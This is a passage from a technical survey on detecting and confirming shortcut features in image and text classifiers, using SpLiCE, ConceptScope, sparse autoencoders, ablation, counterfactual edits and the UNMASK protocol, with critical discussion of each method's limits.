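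Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are well suited to this sort of discovery. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on a concept someone has already named, and think this explains many of the disappointing results. The distinction seems useful for shortcuts, where the main difficulty is finding a cue that nobody suspects.

### SpLiCE

SpLiCE avoids the naming problem by using a dictionary of words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, exploit the fact that CLIP represents images and captions in the same space. They collected the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from captions of the kind CLIP learned from, and embedded each with CLIP's text encoder. These embeddings are the columns of a fixed dictionary $C$. For an image with embedding $u$,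 SpLiCE solves

$$\min_{a \,\ge\, 0}\; \lVert C a - u\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert a\rVert_1.$$

This is a lasso, but it runs separately on each image and doesn't involve a label. The solution $a$ typically has 5 to 20 non-zero weights, each attached to a word. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because the opposite of a concept like "tiger" rarely means anything. They also subtract the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average text embedding from the text embeddings before solving, because the two kinds lie in different regions of the space.

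To look for dataset bias, SpLiCE averaged the concept weights over all images of a class. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest concepts for the class "woman". The only clothing concepts in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Inspection of the 600 images in the "woman" class found at least 70 that showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. SpLiCE also linked ImageNet's monarch butterflies to "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch images in the validation set contained purple flowers.

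Some concepts reflect CLIP more than the images. "Doll" was the seventh strongest concept for "kimono", although every image in the class showed a real person. Someone who used the list without checking the images would have reported a bias that the dataset doesn't have.

SpLiCE can also be applied to a model's decisions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its embedding with that of a sentence such as "A photo of a camel", so the sentence's embedding serves as the class weights. Apart from the centring and rescaling, a word's contribution is its weight in the image's decomposition times the dot product of the word's and the sentence's embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the words affect decisions by removing "glasses" and "eyewear" from the decompositions of CelebA portraits. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at judging gender fell only from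 97% to 96%.

SpLiCE's main weakness is its reconstruction error. With a readable number of words, its classifications were nearly as accurate as CLIP's, but the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer to the originals than those built from a random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP that isn't about the image's meaning. Some of the lost information could equally be cues with no short name, such as a camera's colour cast, which a dictionary of words can't reveal. An SAE is more likely to reveal such cues because it learns its dictionary from the activations.

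### ConceptScope

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, try to automate judging which concepts belong to the label. They train an SAE on CLIP's representations of image patches from ImageNet. Averaging a latent over the patches gives its strength in the image, and its values on individual patches give a rough mask of where the concept is. They call a concept a *target* if it is essential for recognising the class, like a turtle's shell, and *context* otherwise. A context concept counts as *bias* if it is unusually strong in that class.

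To separate target from context, they compare three versions of each image: the whole image, the image with the concept's region hidden, and the concept's region alone. CLIP scores how well each version matches the class name. With $P$ for that score, the alignment of a concept with a class is the average over the class's images of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_{\text{whole}}}{P_{\text{hidden}}} + \frac{P_{\text{alone}}}{P_{\text{whole}}}\right).$$

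The first ratio is high if the concept is necessary, and the second if it is sufficient. Concepts well above the class average are targets. Of the rest, any with an average strength at least one standard deviation above the mean are bias concepts.

Choi and Lim tested this on a standard bias discovery task, in which each class in the training set has its own spurious cue and some test images combine a class with another class's cue. A method must find those images, and is scored by the share of its ten highest-ranked images that contain the cue. The three competing methods, DOMINO, FACTS and ViG-Bias, train a classifier and look for groups of images on which it fails. The NICO++ dataset contains photographs of objects in different settings, in versions with increasingly strong correlations.

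| Dataset | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| NICO++, weakest correlation | 72.9% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 24.0% |
| NICO++, stronger correlation | 73.1% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 24.0% |
| NICO++, strongest correlation | 74.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 24.0% |

Waterbirds and CelebA are so easy that the best three methods score about the same, but ConceptScope clearly leads on NICO++. However, the task tests whether a method finds a cue in the data, and ConceptScope would give the same answer for every classifier trained on that data. Choi and Lim point out that searching for failures has the opposite problem. If the test set contains no birds away from their usual background, the classifier doesn't fail and the method finds nothing.

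On datasets without labelled cues, ConceptScope linked mannequins to necklaces, bridegrooms to East Asian settings and ice rinks to New York City. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle images were taken on beaches and 15% underwater.

Choi and Lim then sorted ImageNet test images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and measured the accuracy of 34 networks on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, followed by strong target with weak bias, weak target with strong bias, and both weak. The networks therefore seem to depend more on the object than on its usual surroundings, but still do worse without those surroundings. Part of the drop may be because unusual pictures can be harder in other ways.

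One weakness is that ConceptScope uses CLIP to determine which concepts count as targets. If CLIP recognises turtles partly by the beach, hiding the beach lowers the score, and ConceptScope may classify the beach as a target concept and never report it. This is a realistic worry because Li and colleagues found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

### Ranking concepts by the model's mistakes

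Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, rank concepts using the model's mistakes on images with ordinary class labels. Their dictionary comes from non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. This method also represents activations as sums of parts, but they use only eight or ten concepts per class. The same ranking could be applied to SAE latents.

The idea is easiest to follow on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour in 95% of training images. If most 1s are red, a network that relies on colour will miss a cyan 1 and mistake a red 4 for a 1. Correcting the first mistake would require more "red" in the network's activations, and correcting the second would require less. The activations for the shape of a 1 should change less, because the cyan 1 already has that shape and the red 4 doesn't.

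Vitry and colleagues measure this by changing the activations, not the weights. They take one gradient step that lowers the error $L$ on a misclassified image,

$$h' = h - \eta\,\nabla_h L,$$

and check which concepts switch on or off. With $I_k(h) = 1$ if concept $k$ is active and 0 otherwise, the bias score for a class is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{missed}}\big[I_k(h') - I_k(h)\big] + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{false alarms}}\big[I_k(h) - I_k(h')\big]\Big).$$

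In a classifier with two classes and a linear decision layer, this is closely related to the contribution formula. If $w_y$ and $w_o$ are the weights of the correct class and the other class, and $p_y$ is the probability of the correct one, the step works out as

$$h' = h + \eta\,(1 - p_y)\,(w_y - w_o).$$

The step always follows the difference between the two sets of weights, so it tends to switch on the concepts that contribute most to the correct class. A core concept may contribute just as much as the background, but it gets a lower bias score because it is already active on the missed images and absent from the false alarms, so it has less room to change. This also suggests why the scores became more reliable with larger steps and then levelled off, since only the step's direction matters once it is much larger than the original activations.

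On Waterbirds, concepts with a bias score above 0.55 were mostly background, with open water for waterbirds and dense vegetation for landbirds. On Colored MNIST, the high-scoring concepts aligned with the colour, and no concept scored above 0.7 in networks trained without the correlation. Vitry and colleagues then removed concepts scoring above 0.55 from the activations, without retraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and "audit images" are the images used to find the concepts.

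| Dataset | Original network | High-scoring concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST, audit images with the same colours | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Colored MNIST, audit images with random colours | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Colored MNIST, audit images with other colours | 31.2% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

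The Waterbirds result is convincing. On CelebA, the results of random removal varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak. On Colored MNIST, removing the suspected concepts never helped, even though its cue is the simplest of the three. Vitry and colleagues think colour and shape were so entangled in the activations that removing one damaged the other. If so, the ranking can find the right concept even when it can't be removed without damaging another.

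The method also missed one cue, the grey colour of most 9s. No concept for grey appeared in any of the ten runs with each kind of audit set. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treats grey as the default and barely encodes it. An SAE could also miss such a cue, because its latents represent what is present, and a network can use the absence of something as a cue.

On CelebA, where gender is the known cue for hair colour, the high-scoring concepts correlated only weakly with gender. They responded to things like hair length, lips and eye make-up. Someone searching for a single "gender" concept would have dismissed them. The method also needs the model to make enough mistakes, and an accurate model may not make many on test data that has the usual correlation.

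### Chance hits

If an SAE has 32,768 latents and none of them is related to the label, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about 1,600 by chance. The simplest way to guard against this is to choose latents on one part of the data and test them on another, as *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* does. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends following the search with formal statistical tests designed for large numbers of variables.

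Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the share of chance hits with *model-X knockoffs*. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents. Since the procedure doesn't use the labels to build it, it carries no information about the label beyond what the real latents already contain. A sparse regression then predicts the label from the real latents and knockoffs together. Each latent gets the statistic

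$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

which compares its weight with its knockoff's. For a latent that adds nothing, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of latents below $-t$ estimates the number of chance hits above $t$. The method keeps the latents with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries it will tolerate.

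Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. At $q = 0.1$, the method kept 129 latents. By the formula, at most 11 latents were equally far below zero.

A latent can fail the test for lack of data or because another latent carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the latents are noise or spurious doesn't follow. The 10% limit holds on average over repeated experiments, not necessarily for a particular set of 129, and it requires a good model of how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar uses a bell curve, which is a poor fit for activations that are often exactly zero.

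Knockoffs also address a different problem from shortcuts. In this setting, a "spurious" association is one that arose by chance. The link between water and waterbirds is real in the training data, so a water latent could easily pass the test. It could also fail even if the classifier relied on it heavily, because knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about the label *given all the others*. If other latents identified the bird perfectly, the background would add nothing, and an ideal test would discard the water latent.

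Ranking latents by contribution largely avoids chance hits. The dot product $w_c \cdot v_m$ comes directly from the weights, so having more latents doesn't make a large dot product more likely to be a coincidence in the labels.

### Latents that mix correlated features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an SAE mixes features that tend to occur together when L0, the number of latents that may be active at once, is too low. This is a more serious criticism of using SAEs to find spurious correlations, because a core feature and a spurious cue tend to occur together.

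Suppose that beaks and water are two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, that 95% of the images with a beak also have water, and that the SAE can use only one latent per image. A pure beak latent reconstructs the beak but not the water, so its squared error on these images averages 0.95. A latent that points halfway between the two directions has no error on images with both and an error of 0.5 on images with only a beak, for an average of 0.025. Training therefore strongly favors the mixed latent.

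Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data where they knew the true features. With five features, two active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then initialized another SAE with the correct features and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It drifted from that solution, and the latents for four of the features each came to include a component of the fifth feature, which was correlated with them. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative.

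In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually choose the SAE with the lowest error at a given sparsity, so here they would have chosen the wrong dictionary. Too low an L0 affected every latent, while too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

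The damage also affects the contribution formula. Suppose a "beak" latent's direction is the beak direction plus 0.3 times the water direction, and the classifier's weights have a dot product of 0.2 with the beak direction and 1.0 with the water direction. The latent's dot product with the weights is then $0.2 + 0.3 \times 1.0 = 0.5$, so 60% of its contribution comes from water. Its top images would all show beaks, mostly in front of water, and a person would probably label it a core feature.

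Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking L0 without labels by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions. Mixed latents share components, so their directions are more alike. In the artificial data, the similarity was lowest at the true L0. In two small language models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents predicted known concepts best near that same value. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100. The similarity can stay almost flat over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out a value that is far too low than for finding the best one.

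*Aligned Training* (2026) tests the separation more directly with a benchmark adapted from an editing method called SHIFT. A classifier learns to predict a person's profession from latents, using data in which profession is correlated with gender. The gender latents are then zeroed, and accuracy is measured on balanced data. In Gemma 2 2B, standard SAE training did slightly better than the paper's new method up to an L0 of about 110. Above that, the new method did better by a growing margin, so comparing SAEs at a single sparsity could favour the wrong one.

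### Are the neurons readable already?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata questions whether SAEs are necessary. The essay revisits InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first studied neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained it with modern architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, rather than neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of things.

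Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread over several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no second published example. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what someone considers one thing.

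If this is right, Wong and colleagues' original approach may work on modern networks without an SAE. That would remove the reconstruction error, the choice of L0 and the risk that the SAE introduces a mixture the network doesn't have. The evidence is still limited, since the clearest result comes from one architecture and the essay's claim is a working hypothesis.

Readable neurons also wouldn't necessarily separate a cue from the object. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A hummingbird neuron could plausibly come to include feeders in the same way, and it would be easy to label "hummingbird" even though it also responded to the shortcut. *QPM* reports a similar difficulty with newer ResNet-50 weights, where many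 deep features responded to a single class. An SAE might split the hummingbird neuron into bird and feeder features, but only if the two appear separately often enough in its training data and L0 is high enough to keep them apart.

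## How is it confirmed that a suspected feature drives predictions?

Suppose the sparse decision layer for "waterbird" gives a large weight to a feature, and the images that activate it most all show lakes. To conclude that the original network uses water as a shortcut through this feature, we have to show three things. First, water itself activates the feature, rather than something that often appears with it, such as ducks. Second, the feature changes the class score. Third, the effect holds in the original network, because the sparse layer is a substitute with different weights.

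| Test | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|
| Add or remove water in an image and record the feature | Water activates the feature |
| Fix the feature at zero or its average and record the sparse layer's score | The feature changes the score in the sparse substitute |
| Fix the feature and record the original layer's score | The feature changes the score in the original network |
| Add or remove water and record the original network's score | The original network uses water, through this feature or another |

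Editing the image and recording the original network's score is enough to confirm a shortcut, because the network relies on water no matter which feature carries that information. Removing the shortcut from the network also requires knowing which feature carries the information.

In a linear decision layer, a single edit can show how much of the effect passes through the feature. If the edit changes deep feature $j$ by $\Delta h_j$, the score changes by exactly

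$$\Delta s = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta h_j.$$

Suppose removing the water from an image lowers the waterbird score by 2.5 and the suspected feature's value from 1.2 to 0.2. If the feature has a weight of 1.5, it accounts for 1.5 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 1.5 of the 2.5 drop. Repeating the calculation with the original layer's weights gives the feature's share of the drop in the original network.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a feature's value with a fixed one and measures how the prediction changes. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ and activation $h_j$, replacing the activation with $a$ gives the score

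$$s' = s - w_j\,(h_j - a).$$

In zero ablation $a$ is 0, and in average ablation it is the feature's average over some set of images.

For example, a two-class classifier might turn a score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and give an image a score of 2.0, for a probability of 0.88. The suspected feature has a weight of 1.5, an activation of 1.2 on this image and an average activation of 0.2. Replacing the activation with its average (average ablation) lowers the score by $1.5 \times (1.2 - 0.2) = 1.5$, to 0.5, and the probability to 0.62. Setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) lowers the score by $1.5 \times 1.2 = 1.8$, to 0.2, and the probability to 0.55.

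The same ablation can change the probability by a lot or a little, depending on the image's original score. If the score had been 6.0, average ablation would have moved the probability only from 0.998 to 0.989. It is therefore better to report the change in score along with the share of predictions that flip.

Zero ablation compares the image with one in which the feature is off. This makes sense for a feature that is off on most images. If a feature is never near zero on real images, zero ablation also removes an amount that every image has, which exaggerates what is special about this one. Average ablation avoids this by comparing the image with a typical one. (For the standardised features that the elastic net uses, zero already is the average.)

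The result of average ablation depends on which images are averaged, especially when the cue is correlated with the class. Suppose a water feature is 1.2 on images with water and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.31 over the whole Waterbirds training set, but 1.14 over the waterbirds alone, since 95% of them are on water. With a weight of 1.5, ablating the feature on a water image lowers the score by 1.33 with the training-set average but by only 0.09 with the waterbird average, which would make the feature seem unimportant.

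Both kinds of ablation can also create activations that never occur on real inputs. For example, there may be no real photograph with strong features for ripples and reflections but none for water. A linear decision layer only adds up the remaining terms, but if the ablation is in an earlier layer, the rest of the network has to process an unusual vector. The output may then change because the vector is unusual, even if the network never used the water feature. Taking the replacement value from another real image keeps that feature's value realistic, but the combination of features may still never occur. A sensible control is to ablate other features of similar size and check that the output changes less.

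If ablating a feature has little effect, the model may still rely on the cue. For example, if five features respond to water, ablating one leaves four to carry the same information. Ablating all five together helps, as does editing the water in the image, which changes every feature that responds to it.

### Edits to images and sentences

A counterfactual edit changes only one cue in the input. Wong and colleagues made such edits for cues that their annotators had marked as spurious in ImageNet classifiers. They took images from other classes, marked a region by hand, and blended in a picture of the cue from a web search. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse version of the network predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel".

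These edits test the whole chain from the cue to the sparse layer's prediction. A pasted picture can also cover part of the object, which would be enough to spoil the original prediction. But that wouldn't explain why the new prediction, out of 1,000 classes, was "snorkel", the class expected from the annotators' finding. The evidence about the original network is weaker, because Wong and colleagues report that the edits changed the sparse layer's prediction consistently but the dense layer's only in some cases. They give no rate for either.

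They gave rates for text, using a classifier of film reviews. They took a review classified as positive and looked for words in it that a deep feature's word cloud lists as evidence for that prediction. They picked one such word and feature at random, then replaced the word with a random one from the same feature's opposite cloud. Changing "likable" to "irritating" in one review lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.34, and changing "marvel" to "failure" in another lowered it from 0.73 to 0.31.

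The swaps flipped the predicted sentiment 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. Wong and colleagues counted only reviews for which both layers yielded a swap. The difference suggests that a feature in the sparse layer is a better guide to what will change the prediction. It doesn't show whether the sparse layer's findings carry over to the original, since each layer was tested on its own swaps. The experiment also lacks a baseline for replacing a positive word with any negative word, which should affect a good sentiment classifier anyway. "Marvel" and "failure" are core features of a review's sentiment, so the experiment tests whether the features lead to real causes and has little to do with shortcuts.

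The earlier test with the word "christianity" gives better evidence of a shortcut, because Wong and colleagues ran the same edited comments through both the sparse and the original classifier.

### Errors that disappear when one feature is zero

Ablation can also start from the model's mistakes. For an image of class $l$ that the network assigns to class $p$, Wong and colleagues calculated how much each deep feature favours the wrong class over the right one,

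$$\gamma_i = (w_{pi} - w_{li})\,h_i(x),$$

and set the feature with the largest $\gamma_i$ to zero. In their main text, they report that this corrected over 30% of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet. For the adversarially trained network that they used in the follow-up study, the figure was 26%, or 5,673 images.

Zeroing the feature lowers the wrong class's lead over the right class by $\gamma_i$, so the repair works if $\gamma_i$ is larger than the lead and no third class then scores higher than the right one. For example, a feature that contributes 0.4 is enough to overturn a lead of 0.3. In many of the repaired errors, the wrong class may therefore have led only narrowly. Choosing the most helpful feature separately for each image also makes success more likely. Wong and colleagues don't report how many correct predictions would become wrong if the same feature were set to zero for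 every image.

They then tested whether people could see why the feature was active. Annotators saw a misclassified image and two synthesised images, without class names. One synthesised image showed the feature that most favoured the correct class. The other showed either the feature behind the error or, as a control, a random feature.

| Second feature shown | Annotators found it in the image | Annotators found it the better match |
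|---|---|---|
| The feature behind the error | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| A random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

The control rules out the possibility that annotators found every pattern in every image, so in most of these cases the image probably contained something like the pattern that activated the feature. The control does not test the effect of zeroing a feature, though, because nobody set the random feature to zero.

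A feature that causes an error isn't always spurious. The network often confuses piers with suspension bridges, and the sparse layer uses several of the same features for both. Some of these features may represent real parts of both structures. If so, they are valid evidence for either label, and the network needs another feature to tell the two apart.

### The UNMASK protocol

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, describes a more complete procedure for text classifiers and is a good example to follow when confirming a suspected cue. Its candidate cues are executable rules about the text, such as "the second sentence contains *never*, *no* or *not*", rather than learned features, so it can show that a model uses a cue but not which feature represents it.

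The main test was on MNLI, where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The pipeline gives small batches of examples, without their labels, to GPT-4o, which proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a rule in a line of code. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not. The pipeline then merges near-duplicate rules and runs each remaining rule on 5,000 training examples.

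The pipeline then filters the rules with statistical tests. A rule must be associated with a label on one part of the data, after correcting for the number of tests, and again on a held-out part. The odds of the label must also be at least 1.5 times as high when the rule is true as when it is false (an odds ratio of at least 1.5). The pipeline discards a rule that is true for more than 90% of a label's examples, because it may be part of the label's definition. On MNLI, 625 raw proposals became 172 distinct working rules, and the pipeline kept the ten with the best scores.

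The next step is the first that depends on the model under test. It tests the model's predictions on real examples that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one associated with it. If the model predicts the cue's label more often on these than on examples without the cue, the rule goes on to the final test. This screen is useful because it needs no edits, but the examples may have other things in common that mislead the model.

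The final test is a counterfactual edit. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the rule becomes false while the correct label stays the same. Running the rule again confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the old label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For $n$ accepted pairs of an original $x_i$ and an edited version $x_i'$, the effect on the cue's label $y$ is

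$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(y \mid x_i') - p(y \mid x_i)\big].$$

Under the protocol, a cue counts as used if this average is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. A full run on MNLI cost about $10 in language model calls.

### Which cues the models used

On MNLI, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa, a later model with more pretraining, used six. Each model used the same cues in all three of its training runs. The table shows six of the cues. The probability changes it lists appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the cues that only BERT used.

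| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Change in probability | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Used | Used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | Used | Used |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Used | Used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | Used | Not confirmed |
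| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 points | Used | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Both models learned from the same data, so the odds ratios couldn't have predicted the difference between them. Both models used negation, which had the lowest odds ratio of the ten cues.

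A high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a cue, as *UNMASK* also concludes, but the cue in the bottom row is poor evidence for this. It affected BERT more than two cues that passed the test did, and it failed because only 27 distinct pairs were available, which gave the test about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. RoBERTa's results on the opposite absolutes, with 47 pairs, are also uncertain. The fourth cue in the table is the clearest case of a cue that one model used and the other did not, since RoBERTa showed almost no effect across 78 pairs.

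On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, both models used all ten cues, six of which were words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43.0 points, even though the edits were meant to keep the comments toxic. The largest effect, 66.8 points, came from derogatory words like "idiot" and "stupid". But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a cue that passes the test may not be spurious, even though the model uses it.

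The results on sentiment were the opposite. The statistical tests selected ten cues from each of two sets of film reviews, nearly all of them words of praise or criticism, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty had enough examples for the final test, and BERT used none of them. The average changes were −0.3 and −0.7 points. This experiment used one model and one training run.

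This result means that BERT doesn't depend on any of these words when the rest of the review makes the same point. *UNMASK* removes the word but keeps the review's sentiment, which the remaining text must then express. Reviews in the longer set average 231 tokens, so there is usually plenty of other evidence. *UNMASK* treats the result as correct because such words are what the task measures, but its appendix adds that the models have learned to ignore them, which can't be right as stated. A sentiment classifier should respond to a word like "terrible", and the sparse classifier that Wong and colleagues tested changed its answer when they changed a review's sentiment by replacing "marvel" with "failure".

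A test for a shortcut should keep the label fixed, because the prediction shouldn't change if the correct answer hasn't. But core features can also pass or fail this test, depending on how much other evidence the text contains. The insults passed and the words of praise failed, though both are real evidence for their labels.

### What else an edit changes

An edit rarely changes only one thing. When an example contains several cues, the standard version of the *UNMASK* protocol removes them together and attributes the whole effect to each one. Three of the nine cues that BERT used on MNLI measure how many words the sentences share, so the protocol probably counted one shortcut three times. On CivilComments, a stricter version removed one cue at a time and kept the rest. Nine of the ten cues still passed on BERT, but interjections did not.

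Rewriting can also make an example harder. Suppose the premise is "The old dog slept on the sofa" and the hypothesis is "The old dog slept". Removing the shared words without changing the label requires a hypothesis like "An elderly pet was resting". Even a model that uses the meaning of both sentences might give the correct label a lower probability for the rewritten pair, because the inference now also depends on a dog being a pet. The drop in probability would then be partly due to the added difficulty.

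The original examples also come from the training data. A model may be more confident on a sentence it was trained on than on any rewording of it, even if the rewording keeps the cue. The tiny changes on film reviews suggest that rewording alone doesn't always have a large effect, but those texts are longer and the task is easier. A better check would add a placebo edit, which rewrites the example by a similar amount but leaves the cue in place. The effect of the cue would then be the difference between the effects of the two edits.

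Some edits change the correct label by accident. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The 10% error rate on MNLI could matter. If the model correctly lowered its probability from 0.9 to 0.1 on one edit in ten, the average would fall by 8 points, about as much as it did for negation. The effect on the average is probably smaller, because the five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and the reviewer applied a strict standard.

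These problems affect images too. Replacing the water behind a gull also changes the colours and lighting of the picture and may leave a visible edge around the bird. Trying several different backgrounds would help, since a real effect of removing the water should appear with each of them.

The protocol can't find cues that nobody can write as a rule, such as a topic or writing style. Inspecting learned features could suggest such cues, and most of the remaining steps would still apply. Researchers would need another way to check that an edit had removed the cue, perhaps a human reader. They could also measure the suspected feature before and after each edit to see whether the edit changed the prediction through that feature.

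### Probes that detect something else

Training a probe for a suspected cue and ablating the direction it finds in the activations tests whether predictions depend on the cue only if that direction represents the cue. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that the direction often represents things that merely accompany the cue.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes on a ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. For each object, they then collected *false positives*, images without the object in which the probe had wrongly detected it. They trained a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary images without the object. Although none of the second probe's training images contained the object, it could tell whether the object was present in test images with 74% accuracy on average,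 compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

A probe for cars also responded to roads and vegetation. A probe for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. The training sets were small, with far fewer images than the activations had dimensions, so every probe could separate its training images perfectly, and the car probe could do this by detecting roads instead of cars.

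The directions of the two probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones). This is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the second probe used images selected using the first, which guarantees some similarity. The false positives may also include objects that resemble the target class. If a probe for cars wrongly accepts trucks, the second probe can learn to detect wheels and metal, which are not spurious background features.

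A *difference-of-means direction*, the average activation with a cue present minus the average with it absent, has the same weakness. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that these directions were very similar to those from ordinary probes. Waterbirds shows how this could produce a false confirmation. Suppose the activations are the sum of a part for the bird and a part for the background. In the training set, the share of waterbirds is 0.836 higher with water than without it, so the difference-of-means direction for water is

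$$d = (\text{water} - \text{forest}) + 0.836\,(\text{waterbird} - \text{landbird}).$$

Removing this direction from the activations would change the predictions even of a classifier that used only the bird, so the test would wrongly confirm a shortcut. To avoid this, we can calculate the difference separately for waterbirds and landbirds, so that the part for the bird cancels out, and then average the two results. This works only for labelled correlates.

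Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had some success with probes that must also locate the object in the image. These probes responded less to roads around cars and water around boats, but training them requires outlines of the object.

### Latents that don't affect the output

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels for the cue. Stevens and colleagues tested its latents by editing one at a time while keeping the reconstruction error. CLIP correctly identified a photograph of a blue jay, but when they suppressed a latent for blue feathers, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

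In another test, suppressing a latent for sand in a model that labels each part of a scene changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" but left the other labels unchanged. Changes this specific are hard to explain as general damage to the activations. However, these tests are single examples and don't give rates over many images. Blue feathers are also a core feature of a blue jay, so that example does not test a spurious feature.

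Ablating a latent can also have no effect even when its direction closely matches a feature's. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this in a small artificial network with known features. Bal trained two SAEs on the network's activations, one good and one deliberately poor, and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction. A match counted as successful if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90. The good SAE had successful matches for all 22 features that the network represented well. But two of the matched latents, both with a similarity above 0.999, were never active in 500 samples containing their feature, so setting them to zero changed nothing. The same was true of 3 of the poor SAE's 18 successful matches.

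In the good SAE, this happened because the network had stored two features in opposite directions along the same line. One latent pointed along this line, but its activation couldn't be negative, so it responded to one feature and stayed at zero for the other. The matching ignored the sign, so it paired both features with this latent. The problem is therefore partly due to the matching, and the SAE may have represented the second feature with other latents that were slightly less well aligned.

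When Bal forced the same latents to a negative value, they could still change the output by raising the feature that had never activated them. Setting a latent to an artificial value, called *steering*, can thus have a strong effect even if the latent plays no part in how the model handles real inputs. For a suspected shortcut, steering is weaker evidence than ablation on real images that contain the cue.

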